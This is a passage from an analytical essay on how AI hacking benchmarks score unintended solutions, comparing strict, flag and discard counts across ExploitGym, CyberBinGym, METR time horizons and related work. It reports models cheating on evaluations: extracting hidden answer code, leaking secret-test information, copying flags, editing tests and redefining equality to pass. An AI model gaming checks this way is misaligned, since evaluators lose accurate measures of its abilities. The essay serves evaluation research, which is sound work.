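- The strict count treats unintended solves as failures: I ÷ N.
- Discarding removes those tasks, as if the agent had never tried them: I ÷ (N − U).

For the agent above, these give 6 ÷ 10, 4 ÷ 10 and 4 ÷ 8.

If the score is meant to show how well an agent exploits the vulnerabilities it was assigned, each formula assumes something about what the agent would have done with the unplanned routes closed. Let q be the share of the U tasks that it would then have solved as planned, so that its score would be (I + qU) ÷ N. The flag count is right if q is 1, and the strict count is right if q is 0. Discarding is right if the agent would have solved those tasks as often as it solved the rest. In the example, it solved half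 of the other eight, so it would have solved one of the two, and its score would be 5 ÷ 10.

Discarding never gives a lower score than the strict count or a higher one than the flag count, but it may not be a fair compromise because the discarded tasks are not a random sample. *ExploitGym* describes two patterns in transcripts of unintended solves. More often, the agent was studying the assigned flaw, found a more powerful one nearby and switched to it. Less often, it decided that it couldn't exploit the assigned flaw and looked elsewhere. Agents in the first group might well have succeeded with the assigned flaw, while those in the second had already given up on it.

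Discarding also rewards shortcuts. Suppose an agent can solve two of ten tasks as intended, for a score of 20%. If it takes shortcuts on five of the other eight, the evaluator discards those five and the score rises to 2 ÷ 5, or 40%, though the agent is no better at hacking. CAISI wants evaluators to enforce their rules so that models can't score higher by ignoring them, and discarding doesn't achieve that. CAISI suggests discarding only where violations are rare, and in that case it barely changes the score. With 1,000 attempts, 200 intended solves and three discarded attempts, the score goes from 20.0% to 20.1%.

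Discarding works better when the agent has several attempts at each task. Suppose it tries the bookshop six times, uses the injection three times, downloads the backup twice and fails once. The evaluator can drop the two backup attempts and score the task at three out of four. This estimates what the agent would have done from its other attempts at the same task, rather than from its results on other tasks. If all six attempts used the backup, no attempts remain to score.

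### Repairing the task and running it again

The evaluator can measure q instead of guessing it by deleting the backup file, running the agent on the repaired shop and checking whether it gets the flag. None of the three formulas could have predicted that success rates would drop by up to 32.5% after the repairs to CVE-Bench.

An evaluator who repairs a task should run every model on it again, including those that never found the shortcut, or their scores will come from different tests. One repair may not be enough, because the agent may find another shortcut.

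Running the agents again is fairly cheap. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 cost an estimated $34.55 per task on average, so repeating its 90 unintended solves would cost about $3,100, a tenth of the cost of its full run. Repairing the tasks would be much more work. Somebody would have to fix each flaw the agent had used, in up to 90 old programs, without disturbing the assigned flaw. Even a careful repair could shift the program's data in memory and make the assigned flaw easier or harder to exploit.

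An easier substitute is to leave the route open but forbid its use, as Kouremetis and colleagues did in their second round on Cybench. Clean solves rose from 130 to 174, an increase equal to 59% of the 75 first-round solves that had involved some form of cheating.

Using the strict count would have meant assuming that the agents could solve none of those 75 honestly, and discarding them would have meant assuming about 32%, if every model attempted all 23 tasks. Both figures were too low in this case. The comparison is rough because the researchers defined cheating so broadly that many of the 75 solves may already have been honest. On a benchmark where agents take shortcuts only after failing to solve a task the intended way, the share they can solve honestly could be close to zero.

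### ExploitGym under each count

ExploitGym reports how many flags each tested model captured and how many of those it captured through the assigned flaw. The three percentages in the table are calculated from those totals, with N = 898, and do not appear in the paper.

| Model | Flags | Through the assigned flaw | Flag count | Strict count | Discard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 25.2% | 17.5% | 18.9% |
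| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 23.4% | 13.4% | 14.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 7.2% | 6.0% | 6.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 4.0% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 2.0% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.8% |

The choice between the flag count and the strict count matters much more here than whether to discard unintended solves. Agents failed most of the 898 tasks, so removing 69 or 90 of them barely changes the scores. Compared with the strict count, discarding raises the top two models by about 1.5 points each, while crediting every flag raises Mythos Preview by 7.7 points and GPT-5.5 by 10.0.

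The distance between those two models also depends on the count. Mythos Preview leads by 16 tasks on flags and by 37 on the strict count, because 43% of GPT-5.5's flags came through some other flaw, compared with 31% of Mythos Preview's. (The paper gives the share of GPT-5.5's flags that used the assigned flaw as 56.7%, but 120 out of 210 is 57.1%. One of the printed numbers is probably slightly wrong.)

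GLM-5.1 is sixth on flags, with 11 to Claude Opus 4.7's nine, but last on the strict count, with four to Opus 4.7's seven. This reversal is weak evidence of a difference in ability, because each model had only one attempt per task. If two equally good models shared 11 successes, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as seven to four more than half the time. The two also failed for different reasons. GLM-5.1 refused 23 tasks on safety grounds, while Opus 4.7 often stopped early after judging the flaw unexploitable. The large differences in the table are the same under all three formulas.

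N is also uncertain. ExploitGym doesn't have a working exploit for every task, and some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit in the way the task requires. Across all its experiments, including some longer runs of six hours, agents succeeded on 239 tasks. If those were the only solvable ones, Mythos Preview's strict score would be 66% and GPT-5.5's 50%. The true number of solvable tasks is probably higher, so these scores are upper limits. They still show that uncertainty about N can matter more than the treatment of unintended solves. Under the strict count, an agent fails if it correctly decides that a flaw is unexploitable and breaks in through another one, even though nobody could have passed that task.

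The strict count also determined which tasks went on to ExploitGym's next experiment. The researchers reran the tasks each model had solved by that count, this time with standard defences switched on, such as loading programs at random memory addresses. Mythos Preview still succeeded on 45 of its 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 21 of its 120. The comparison left out tasks the models had solved through another flaw, so it doesn't show how many of those exploits would have survived the defences.

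### When the count changes the ranking

Milner and colleagues found much more reshuffling when they rescored their six models, counting a flag only if the transcript showed an executed attack. Every model's score fell by between 17.4% and 22.6%, apparently meaning percentage points. Agents recovered 1,056 flags in about 1,390 usable runs (76%), and about 770 of those flags (55% of runs) came from an executed attack.

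The researchers compared the order of models by flags with their order by verified attacks, using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists have the same order and around 0 if they are unrelated. Across all four collections it was 0.60. On Cybench it was 0.88, although Cybench had the smallest share of flags with a demonstrated attack. On a collection of HackTheBox challenges, where that share was much larger, it was −0.06, so the two orders were essentially unrelated. Counting only verified attacks can therefore remove many solves and change the ranking only slightly, or remove fewer and change it a lot. With only six strong models, a few tasks can be enough to reorder them.

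This count is stricter than necessary because it also rejects the 115 flags that human reviewers accepted as the agent's own reasoning. In a cryptography challenge, an agent may solve the equations in its working notes and never run an attack. If the evaluator wants to know whether the agent can do the cryptography, those flags should count.

### Credit for a different flaw

ExploitGym treats unintended exploits as an important sign of capability, but its main result is the strict count, which requires agents to exploit a particular flaw. One reason is that old software often contains easier flaws. The requirement also lets the researchers compare agents on the same problem, and it suits defenders who want to know how serious that flaw is. A company deciding whether to repair a flaw urgently would learn little from an agent that got in some other way.

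*CYBERBINGYM* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses a more permissive rule. The benchmark imitates an attacker who gets a security update before everyone has installed it. The agent receives two compiled versions of a program, from before and after the update, without source code or a description of the flaw. It has to work out what changed and attack a server that still runs the old version. The benchmark has 100 tasks from 53 open-source projects.

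The researchers score crashes and flags separately. For a crash, the agent must submit a crashing input that passes a differential test on the two versions. For a flag, the agent must capture it from the server, and it earns credit only after a person has read the transcript and confirmed that the agent got it by exploiting the program. The reviewer rejects flags that the agent took directly from the test environment or got through a command feature the program already had. An exploit that uses a different flaw in the program still counts.

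| Agent | Found the assigned flaw | Captured the flag |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 | 88% | 20% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 85% | 6% |
| Kimi Code with Kimi K3 | 64% | 0% |

With two scores, it matters less which flaw counts for the flag. The first score measures whether the agent found the assigned flaw, and the second whether it could break in at all. Codex exploited 20 tasks but passed the differential test on only 18 of them. On Poppler, a program for displaying PDF files, its exploit captured the flag but its crashing input failed the test.

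The permissive rule leaves some doubt about the researchers' main claim, that agents can turn updates into working attacks, because an agent that captured the flag through an unrelated flaw might have done so without the update. The researchers therefore audited all 26 successful attempts, 20 by Codex and six by Claude, to see what part the update had played. In 17, the differences between the two versions pointed to the flaw that the agent exploited. In seven, they influenced the search without identifying that flaw. For instance, Codex found that the update to Ghostscript, a program that processes printed documents, fixed a bug that could only leak information. It decided that this wasn't useful and found a different flaw in the code that handles output devices. In the other two attempts, the transcript didn't show that the update had helped.

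This audit labeled the attempts by where the idea for the attack came from. It was separate from the check for cheating, which all 26 had already passed. Codex with GPT-5.6 assigned the labels and had to cite evidence from the transcripts, but the same agent had produced 20 of the attempts. In another experiment that supports the general finding, Codex captured five flags on 20 tasks when it had both versions and two when it had only the old one.

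The labels give some idea of how a strict rule would have changed the scores. Thirteen of Codex's 20 successes and four of Claude's six had a direct link to the update. If only those had counted, Codex would have scored 13% and Claude 4%. Even a success with a direct link may not have used the assigned flaw, because an update can change many things. The median difference between the two versions of the source code was 1,003 lines, including changes unrelated to security.

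ExploitGym and CyberBinGym share 41 cases, and their rules score an attempt at one of them differently. The documented flaw in open62541, software for industrial equipment, made the program fail when it ran out of memory, which an attacker could not exploit. An agent in ExploitGym found an unrelated arithmetic error, used it to take control and captured the flag. The judge model marked the attempt as not using the assigned flaw, so it failed under ExploitGym's rule but would have succeeded under CyberBinGym's. When Wijayadi and colleagues compared the benchmarks on the 41 shared cases, they counted the 18 in which ExploitGym's agents captured the flag, rather than only its strict successes, against the nine that their own agents had exploited.

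The bookshop's backup file would be a borderline case under CyberBinGym's rule. The file is part of the target, but a player who downloads it hasn't exploited an error in the program. A reviewer would have to decide whether the exposed file is a weakness in the shop or a mistake in the test.

### Telling the agent which routes count

A strict count is easier to interpret if the agent knows that only exploiting the assigned flaw counts. If an agent is told only to take a website offline and does so by flooding the server, it has done what it was asked. Marking that as a failure doesn't show that the agent couldn't exploit the assigned flaw, because it had no reason to try.

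CAISI's rewritten CVE-Bench rule states that bypassing the assigned flaw counts as failure. Its example is a generic flooding attack, which also ends the task, so an agent that floods the server can't go on to try the planned attack.

Announcing the rule makes a failure more informative, but it doesn't remove all ambiguity. An agent may flood the server because it can't exploit the flaw, or because it ignores the instruction. Both score zero under the strict count, so an evaluator interested only in hacking skill would still need to read the transcripts to tell them apart.

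A rule can also be too broad. An agent that obeyed CAISI's old ban on looking up further details might not have downloaded the program's source code, so a strict count would have been too low for the most obedient agents.

### One model, three time horizons

The differences in ExploitGym are at most ten percentage points. With other kinds of score, how unintended solves are counted can change the result by a factor of 20 or more. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, reports a "time horizon" for each model. This is the length of task that the model is predicted to complete half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. METR gives the model tasks of different lengths, fits a curve to its success rates and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

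In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that it had detected a higher rate of cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests.

| How METR treats attempts that cheated | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
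|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work.

The estimates are so far apart because the model's success rate on the longest tasks has a large effect on where the curve crosses 50%. Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. A logistic curve (the S-shaped kind METR uses) drawn through those two points, with each doubling of task length as an equal step, crosses 50% at about 11 hours. Now suppose many of the failures at 32 hours were successes achieved by cheating, and crediting them raises the success rate to 65%. The new curve crosses 50% at about 95 hours, roughly three times the length of the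 longest task. The model was never tested on tasks that long, so the 95-hour estimate comes entirely from extending the curve.

Discarding unintended solves caused a different problem here by leaving METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The remaining tasks aren't enough to determine how well the model does on long work, which is why the interval is so wide.

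METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses more than a hundred software tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so they are not only CTF challenges. METR runs each task six times. AI models, keyword searches and people flag suspicious attempts, and several human reviewers then decide the scores. METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Of the three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, only the 11.3 hours is below that limit.

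METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. A model that finds an unexpected but permitted solution still gets credit. METR notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the same model might have had a different horizon under different prompts, even with the same scoring rule.

METR still had to decide how capable the model was, so it relied on other benchmark results that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

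### Partial credit for following the write-up

A score of only 0 or 1 doesn't show how far an agent got, so some evaluators award points for intermediate steps, usually taken from a write-up. An agent that takes an unplanned route can then be at a disadvantage even if it finds the flag.

*Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) introduces DeepRed, a benchmark of ten challenges from HackMyVM, a site that offers deliberately vulnerable machines. The researchers broke the public write-up for each challenge into checkpoints, such as finding a password or getting command-line access. One AI model summarises each transcript, and a second decides which checkpoints the agent reached. The best of ten models, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, reached 35% of the checkpoints on average. In preliminary tests, no agent completed any challenge, so counting only flags would have given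 every model zero.

Suppose the evaluator of the bookshop set five checkpoints:

1. Discover that an apostrophe breaks the search.
2. Work out the number of columns.
3. List the database's tables.
4. Read the contents of staff_notes.
5. Submit the flag.

A player who lists the tables and then gets stuck scores 60%. The player who downloads the backup, reads staff_notes and submits the flag scores only 40%, because she misses the first three checkpoints. That ranking is defensible if the score is meant to measure SQL injection, but it is the wrong order for measuring who can get into the shop's data.

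Al-Kaswan and colleagues reduce the problem by judging outcomes rather than tools, so an agent that gets a password with an unexpected program still passes the password checkpoint. They also acknowledge that a write-up may describe only one of several possible solutions, and recommend a separate list of checkpoints for each route. However, an evaluator can't write a list in advance for a route nobody knows about yet.

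They describe each of their ten challenges as having a single solution path, and they saw no alternative routes when they checked transcripts by hand. The transcript check is only weak evidence against unplanned routes, because the agents rarely got far enough to find one. A stronger model might find one, and its score could then understate its real progress.

*Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents* (2025) describes CTFJudge, which uses an AI model to compare an agent's whole approach with an expert's write-up. In one case, CTFJudge gave a good score to an agent that followed the expert's method closely but couldn't get the flag because of a problem with the environment. That seems fair, since a flag count would have marked the attempt as a failure. But a system that rewards similarity to the expert is likely to give a lower score to an agent that finds a better way in. Anyone using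 such a score should report it beside the flag count, so that a low score with a captured flag prompts a closer look at the agent's route.

### What developers and institutes say they count

Published reports rarely give enough detail to apply any of the three formulas. None of the reports that Kouremetis and colleagues reviewed described checking cyber results for cheating. OpenAI's system card shows no deduction for o1-preview's shortcuts, so its scoring looks like a flag count.

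Anthropic has added ExploitGym to the cyber tests it reports for Claude Opus 5. On that benchmark, the same runs of Mythos Preview give 226 successes when counted by flags and 157 on the strict count, so readers need to know which count a score uses before comparing it with another. Anthropic found that Opus 5 is better at cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 but substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting vulnerabilities. If that gap resembles the one between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 in ExploitGym, it would be large on any count. A gap like the one between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 would need more care, because it is 16 tasks on flags and 37 on the strict count.

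AISI's definition of cheating doesn't cover an unplanned route inside the target. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported continued improvement on CTF challenges and significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. Those results could therefore include solves that ExploitGym's rule would reject. AISI's approach is closest to CyberBinGym's, which credits any real break-in to the target.

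AISI had little choice but to credit unplanned routes on its Zero Energy range, which has no planted way in. I is therefore zero for every model, and the strict count would be 0% for both GPT-6 Astra, which always succeeded, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which never did. Discarding Astra's unintended solves would leave no runs to score.

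## Whether an unintended solution shows more capability than the task measures

An unintended solution can take far more or far less skill than the challenge's author expected. Under the strict count, GPT-6 Astra gets no credit for Zero Energy, although breaking into a network where nobody planted a way in may be harder than exploiting a planted flaw. In Milner and colleagues' study, all six models solved Robust CBC because the flag was exposed, while the fastest human team took almost 25 hours.

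A captured flag is evidence that the agent has the skills required by the route it took. A task's difficulty rating describes the route the rater had in mind, so it doesn't carry over to other routes. Suppose the bookshop challenge has a medium rating because SQL injection takes some practice. Guessing the filename backup.sql is easy, while discovering an unknown flaw in the database software and using it to read staff_notes is very hard, but the results would list either player as having solved a medium challenge.

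### Which route a difficulty rating describes

The simplest rating is the author's judgement. NYU CTF Bench, for example, uses the score from 1 to 500 points that the contest's authors gave each challenge. An author can only judge the routes she knows about, so this rating normally describes the intended solution.

Cybench's first solve time is how long the fastest team took to submit the flag, whatever method it used. If the fastest team in the bookshop contest found the backup after four minutes, the benchmark would list the bookshop as a four-minute task, and an agent that carried out the injection would get too little credit. If the fastest team did the injection in two hours and nobody noticed the backup, an agent that downloaded the backup would get too much credit.

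*Introducing SOLVE*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for dangerous hacking abilities, raises other objections to solve times. Teams choose when to start a challenge based partly on its points and their time zone. They may spend some of the time waiting for a long calculation to finish. Different contests attract teams of different strength, so an hour in one isn't equivalent to an hour in another.

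SOLVE is the company's alternative. A rater scores four things from 0 to 10: how hard it is to read the code, to discover the vulnerabilities and to develop an exploit, and how much specialist knowledge the solver needs. A formula combines them into a total close to the highest of the four. A newcomer should be able to solve a challenge that scores below 4, while one that scores 9 or above usually needs top security researchers.

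Irregular compared SOLVE scores with results from DownUnderCTF 2023, an Australian contest with 2,073 registered teams. On 16 challenges that the company selected, the scores accounted for about 79% of the variation in the challenge authors' difficulty labels, 83% in the number of solves and 72% in first solve times (the last two on logarithmic scales). Solve counts and solve times accounted for 88% of each other's variation, which Irregular treats as the most that any predictor could achieve. These measures therefore agree fairly well, at least on a small sample from one contest.

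That agreement doesn't help with a route nobody planned. Irregular says a rater has to know the challenge's flaws and its intended solution. It excludes challenges that require finding a zero-day the rater doesn't know about, because a rater can't judge how hard a flaw is to find without knowing what it is.

*Introducing SOLVE+* presents Irregular's newer method, which scores a whole attack step by step. The test designers set the scores before any AI system takes the test, based on how difficult the steps are for humans. Irregular suggests reading a score as "uplift", the gap between what a person could do alone and what they could do with the model. On this reading, a model that completes an expert-level step would give its user expert-level ability. That only holds if the model took the route that the designers scored. If it downloaded backup.sql instead, it did something its user could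 have done with a web browser.

### Routes that took less skill

Copying a flag from a write-up requires no hacking skill, however difficult the challenge is rated. It does take some skill at searching and using tools, and in CAISI's Cybench logs only o3 and GPT-5 managed it. But that skill doesn't help against a target that nobody has written about.

Flooding a server is a real attack, though a crude one. *CVE-Bench* reports that a person needs 5 to 24 hours to reproduce and exploit one of the benchmark's flaws by hand, while GPT-4o's flood of random data took a single command. The attack would be valid evidence if the evaluator wanted to know whether the model could disable a small, unprotected website. It isn't evidence that the model can analyse a web application, which is what takes a person so long.

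A lower score is clearly justified in both examples because the agent skipped the difficult part and did nothing comparable instead. Agents that replaced one piece of hacking with another are harder to judge.

### Switching to a stronger flaw nearby

ExploitGym's tasks start from a known flaw, so they mostly measure exploitation. In the more common kind of unintended solve, the agent switched from that flaw to a more powerful one close by. Examples in *ExploitGym* include neighbouring code that checked its input less carefully and a related flaw that allowed a more reliable exploit.

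An agent that switches from the planned flaw to a new one has done some discovery, which the task didn't ask for. But it was already reading the right part of the program, and it probably switched because the new flaw was easier to exploit, so its route may have involved less exploitation than the planned one.

An unintended solution can be easier or harder than the intended one. SOLVE+ has a formula for combining two skills within one step: if the skills score a and b, the step scores ln(eᵃ + eᵇ − 1). The higher score mostly determines the result, and the other adds a little. Suppose a rater gives the intended solution 7 for exploitation and 0 for discovery, since the task provides the flaw. The total is 7. If the agent instead uses a flaw that rates 5 for discovery and 4 for exploitation, the total is ln(148.4 + 54.6 − 1), or 5.3, so the unintended solution is easier. If that flaw rated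 7 for discovery and 6 for exploitation, the total would be 7.3, and the unintended solution would be slightly harder.

ExploitGym does not rate the flaws that agents switched to, so it is unclear which example is more typical. Its published totals also don't separate flaws that agents discovered from flaws they remembered, so some agents may have discovered less than it seems.

### Giving up on the assigned flaw

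The rarer pattern is more impressive. Some agents concluded that nobody could exploit the assigned flaw under the test's conditions, so they looked for another in parts of the program the task hadn't mentioned. Sometimes they read the source code, and in a few cases they used fuzzing, which means running a program on many automatically generated inputs to see what breaks.

CyberGym's results give a rough idea of how much harder it is to find a flaw than to reproduce one. GPT-4.1 reproduced 9.4% of the flaws when it had a description of each, and 3.5% when it had only the code. The second figure understates its ability to find flaws in general, since an agent got no credit for triggering a different flaw. These ExploitGym agents had to find a flaw without a description and then turn it into an attack that took control of the program. If they didn't already know the flaw, they did much more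 discovery than the task required.

The evidence on exploitation is mixed. The agent built a working exploit, but it also decided, perhaps wrongly, that the assigned flaw was useless. One ExploitGym task concerns V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The input that came with the task crashed only a debug build, a version with extra internal checks that developers use for testing. On the normal build it produced a harmless error message, so an agent could reasonably have stopped there.

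GPT-5.4 kept going and worked out that the error depended on the type of object the program received. It built an object that made V8 read memory it shouldn't have, used that to find where the program kept its data, then took control and captured the flag. The judge accepted that GPT-5.4 had used the assigned flaw. The original report of the flaw dates from October 2025, after the end of GPT-5.4's training data, so the model is unlikely to have remembered a solution. The attack no longer worked with standard defences switched on.

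An agent that had dismissed this flaw and broken in elsewhere would have shown better discovery than GPT-5.4 and perhaps worse exploitation, a difference that a single score can't represent.

### Flaws that CyberGym's agents triggered by accident

CyberGym's differential test gives no credit for inputs that crash the repaired program. When Wang and colleagues examined the 35 inputs that still crashed the newest version, they confirmed nine separate zero-days. These had been in the software for at least 969 days on average, and OSS-Fuzz, the Google service from which the programs come, had apparently missed them.

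The counts differ between versions of the paper and within the published one. An early version reported 15 zero-days. The version that Wang and colleagues published in 2026 at ICLR, a machine learning conference, gives 17 incomplete repairs and 10 zero-days in its introduction, but 18 incomplete repairs and 34 zero-days in its abstract. The 34 include 25 that agents found in a separate experiment with no assigned flaw, which leaves nine. The body of the paper also gives nine zero-days, along with 18 incomplete repairs, so these are probably the corrected figures.

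Wang and colleagues describe the nine zero-days as inadvertent. An agent was trying to trigger one flaw and triggered another without knowing it. Random testing also finds flaws without understanding them. The yield was also low, since the eleven models in the main comparison made 16,577 attempts if each tried all 1,507 tasks. The zero-days are useful to the software's maintainers, but they are weak evidence that an agent could find one on demand.

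The separate experiment is much better evidence. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 the newest versions of 431 projects and asked them to look for any flaw. GPT-4.1 produced 16 crashes, which led to seven confirmed zero-days, and GPT-5 produced 56, which led to 22. Both models found four of the same flaws. GPT-5 had also done better at reproducing known flaws, and the researchers conclude that the benchmark is a reliable proxy for real-world ability, though they compared only two models.

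The paper's early version also credited accidental finds. It counted an attempt as successful if the input reproduced the assigned flaw or crashed the repaired software. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced the flaw on 11.9% of tasks and crashed the repaired software on 2.2%. The published version credits only reproduction.

The early results suggest that the two outcomes depend on somewhat different abilities. Using the same model, two agents designed for CTF challenges were better at crashing repaired versions, while OpenHands, a general coding agent, was better at reproducing the assigned flaw. A single score combining both outcomes would have hidden this difference.

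An evaluator who wants to measure discovery can test it directly. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) requires agents to discover a vulnerability, produce an input that triggers it and then repair it. The benchmark has 920 real vulnerabilities from 139 projects.

### Judging a particular route

When an agent has taken an unplanned route, an evaluator can do several things to estimate how much skill it needed.

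An evaluator can check whether weaker models also found the unintended solution. On CVE-Bench, CAISI saw several models use the same loopholes in particular tasks. The models that bypassed the assigned vulnerabilities ranged from GPT-4o to the much more capable Claude Opus 4, which is good evidence that the loopholes were easy to find.

In ExploitGym, by contrast, the two strongest of the seven models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, account for 159 of the 206 unintended solves, or 77%. That total is the number of captured flags minus the number of strict successes. The same two models account for 277 of the 369 strict successes, or 75%. Breaking in through another flaw therefore separated strong models from weak ones about as well as exploiting the assigned flaw did. If most of these routes had been easy, the weaker models should have had a larger share.

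The number of flags a model captures through flaws other than the assigned ones evidently depends on how readily it abandons its assignment as well as on its ability. Claude Opus 4.6 captured 21 flags this way and GPT-5.4 only 11, although GPT-5.4 captured 54 through the assigned flaws and Claude Opus 4.6 only 15. The totals don't show whether two models found the same flaw in the same program.

Copied flags show another weakness in this test. Copying a Cybench flag involved no hacking, but it might look difficult because few of CAISI's models managed it. Even when the test shows that a route was hard for other models, somebody has to read the transcript to find out why.

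Rerunning the agent with the unintended route closed tests whether it also has the skill the task was meant to measure, though a failure may only reflect bad luck or an intended route that nobody could complete. The result is weak evidence of how hard the unintended route was.

If she is more interested in discovery, she can do the reverse and repair the assigned flaw, leaving the rest of the program alone. An agent that still gets in has found another way in by itself.

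Finally, she can ask experts to rate the route. Raters can't use SOLVE on a flaw they don't know about, but once an agent has exploited it, the transcript and exploit files show what it is. The experts can then score its discovery and exploitation separately, ideally without knowing which model did the work. For the forgotten backup, both scores would be close to zero.

Irregular acknowledges that raters need to know a challenge intimately, which limits how many they can score, and that different experts may give the same vulnerability different scores. It also acknowledges that difficulty for a model may differ from difficulty for a person. Rating all 206 of ExploitGym's unintended solves would be a lot of work, but rating a random sample of 30 would at least show whether the solves were mostly harder or easier than the assigned tasks.

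### Which count suits which purpose

The ExploitGym paper calls the use of flaws other than the intended one "an important capability signal in its own right" but still uses the strict count for its main results. NIST is more concerned that a result obtained through a loophole may not hold outside the test, and that counting such results penalises models that stick more closely to the intent of their instructions. NIST's CAISI advises evaluators to close loopholes and set clear rules so that comparisons are accurate and fair.

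Both positions allow that some unintended solutions show great skill. NIST objects to using them as evidence of something other than that skill. The right count therefore depends on what the evaluator wants to know.

A developer that has promised stronger safeguards once a model becomes capable of serious attacks should count every flag the agent won by breaking into the target, whichever flaw it used, because real attackers have no assigned flaw. The developer should leave out flags that the agent copied or found in the test's own files. For Mythos Preview on ExploitGym, the result would be close to the flag count of 226, less any flags it won with exploits that were already public. The strict count of 157 leaves out dozens of working attacks, and overestimating a model is usually safer than missing a dangerous one.

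Other results in ExploitGym suggest that even 226 could be too low for this purpose. When the researchers extended the time limit from two hours to six, Mythos Preview kept solving tasks, while Claude Opus 4.6 stopped at about 15 within the first half hour. In the two-hour runs, Mythos Preview solved 56 tasks that no other model solved, and GPT-5.5 solved 26 that no other model solved, so an attacker with access to both could use whichever one worked.

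An agent that wins a flag through an old flaw, since repaired, hasn't shown that it could break into current software. So there is good reason to check, as Wang and colleagues did with their crashes, whether the flaw is still present in the newest version and whether anyone had already reported it. The flag still matters even if the flaw has been repaired, because many organisations run old software.

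Irregular's idea of uplift raises a more serious objection. If a route was so easy that the attacker could have taken it unaided, the model has added little. Counting every break-in would then make a model that is good at finding easy routes look as dangerous as one that can exploit the Linux kernel. The developer can avoid this by rating the routes instead of the tasks. If its threshold refers to expert-level attacks, it should count the flags whose routes experts rate at that level, whether or not the routes were planned. An easy route may still matter if a model can try it on thousands of targets, but the developer would need a different threshold for that.

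The strict count is better for ranking models, provided that the agents know the rule, because it gives every model the same problem. If one agent exploits the assigned flaw and another finds an easier one next to it, their flags don't show which is better at either skill. The number of easier flaws also depends on which old programs the researchers happened to choose.

A strict count penalizes good judgement, since a skilled attacker would take the easier way in. A strict ranking measures exploitation of given flaws, so evaluators shouldn't present it as a measure of general hacking ability. Evaluators who want to rank models on breaking in by any means can use a permissive rule like CyberBinGym's, but they should expect the result to depend partly on how many other flaws the targets contain.

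A strict check can also reject valid solutions. Zhu and colleagues revised CVE-Bench to block shortcuts, but they also wanted to account for "legitimate paths that our evaluation doesn't capture". If an agent exploits the assigned flaw in an unusual way and the scoring program misses it, the model drops in the ranking even though it solved the task.

Whatever the purpose, the evaluator should choose the count before seeing the results. Otherwise, a developer that wants to stay below a threshold will be tempted to publish the strict count, and one that wants to advertise its model will be tempted to publish the flag count. Publishing both counts removes this temptation.

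### Tasks that nobody can solve as set

If a task's assigned flaw can't be exploited, every model's strict count on that task is zero. Some of the 659 ExploitGym tasks on which no agent ever succeeded may have such a flaw, although others are surely just difficult.

Impossible tasks lower every model's percentage in a ranking but don't change the order. They are a bigger problem when scores are compared with a danger threshold, because the strict count discards every break-in on these tasks, including those that may show the most discovery.

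The evaluator can avoid this by separating tasks with a known solution from those without one. Some of ExploitGym's Linux kernel tasks come from kernelCTF, a Google programme in which people submit working exploits, so those flaws are known to be exploitable. On these tasks, a strict score of zero means the agent failed. On tasks with no known exploit, she could report strict successes and other break-ins side by side, without treating a shortfall in strict successes as a measure of the agent's limits.

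Asking agents which flaws are unexploitable isn't a safe way to sort the remaining tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early because they had decided a flaw was unexploitable, and GPT-5.4's success with the V8 flaw shows how misleading the first signs can be.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made coding tasks impossible to see what models would do. For *ImpossibleBench*, they took existing tasks and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might call for a function that returns 2 for a certain input, while the altered test expects 3. They told the models to follow the instructions, not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if the tests were wrong, so a model could pass only by cheating.

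GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks that researchers made from SWE-bench by changing one expected value in the tests. When they instead added a test that contradicted an existing one, it passed 54%. Models cheated by editing the tests, by writing code that recognised a test and returned the expected answer, or by redefining "equals" so that every comparison succeeded. On the SWE-bench tasks, models that did better on the original benchmark generally cheated more.

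There are several reasons not to apply that finding directly to hacking tests. The researchers tested only eight models, and the trend had exceptions. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older, less capable Claude Sonnet 3.7. Cheating also depended on the task. GPT-5 cheated on only 2.9% of the altered tasks from LiveCodeBench, a collection of shorter programming problems. The measure also combines willingness to cheat with the ability to do it successfully, so a weak model that tried to fool the tests and failed would look honest.

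Cheating rates also depended on the prompt's wording. On one set of tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with a loose prompt and 1% with a strict one. That gap is larger than most differences between models, so a ranking by cheating rate applies only to the prompt that produced it.

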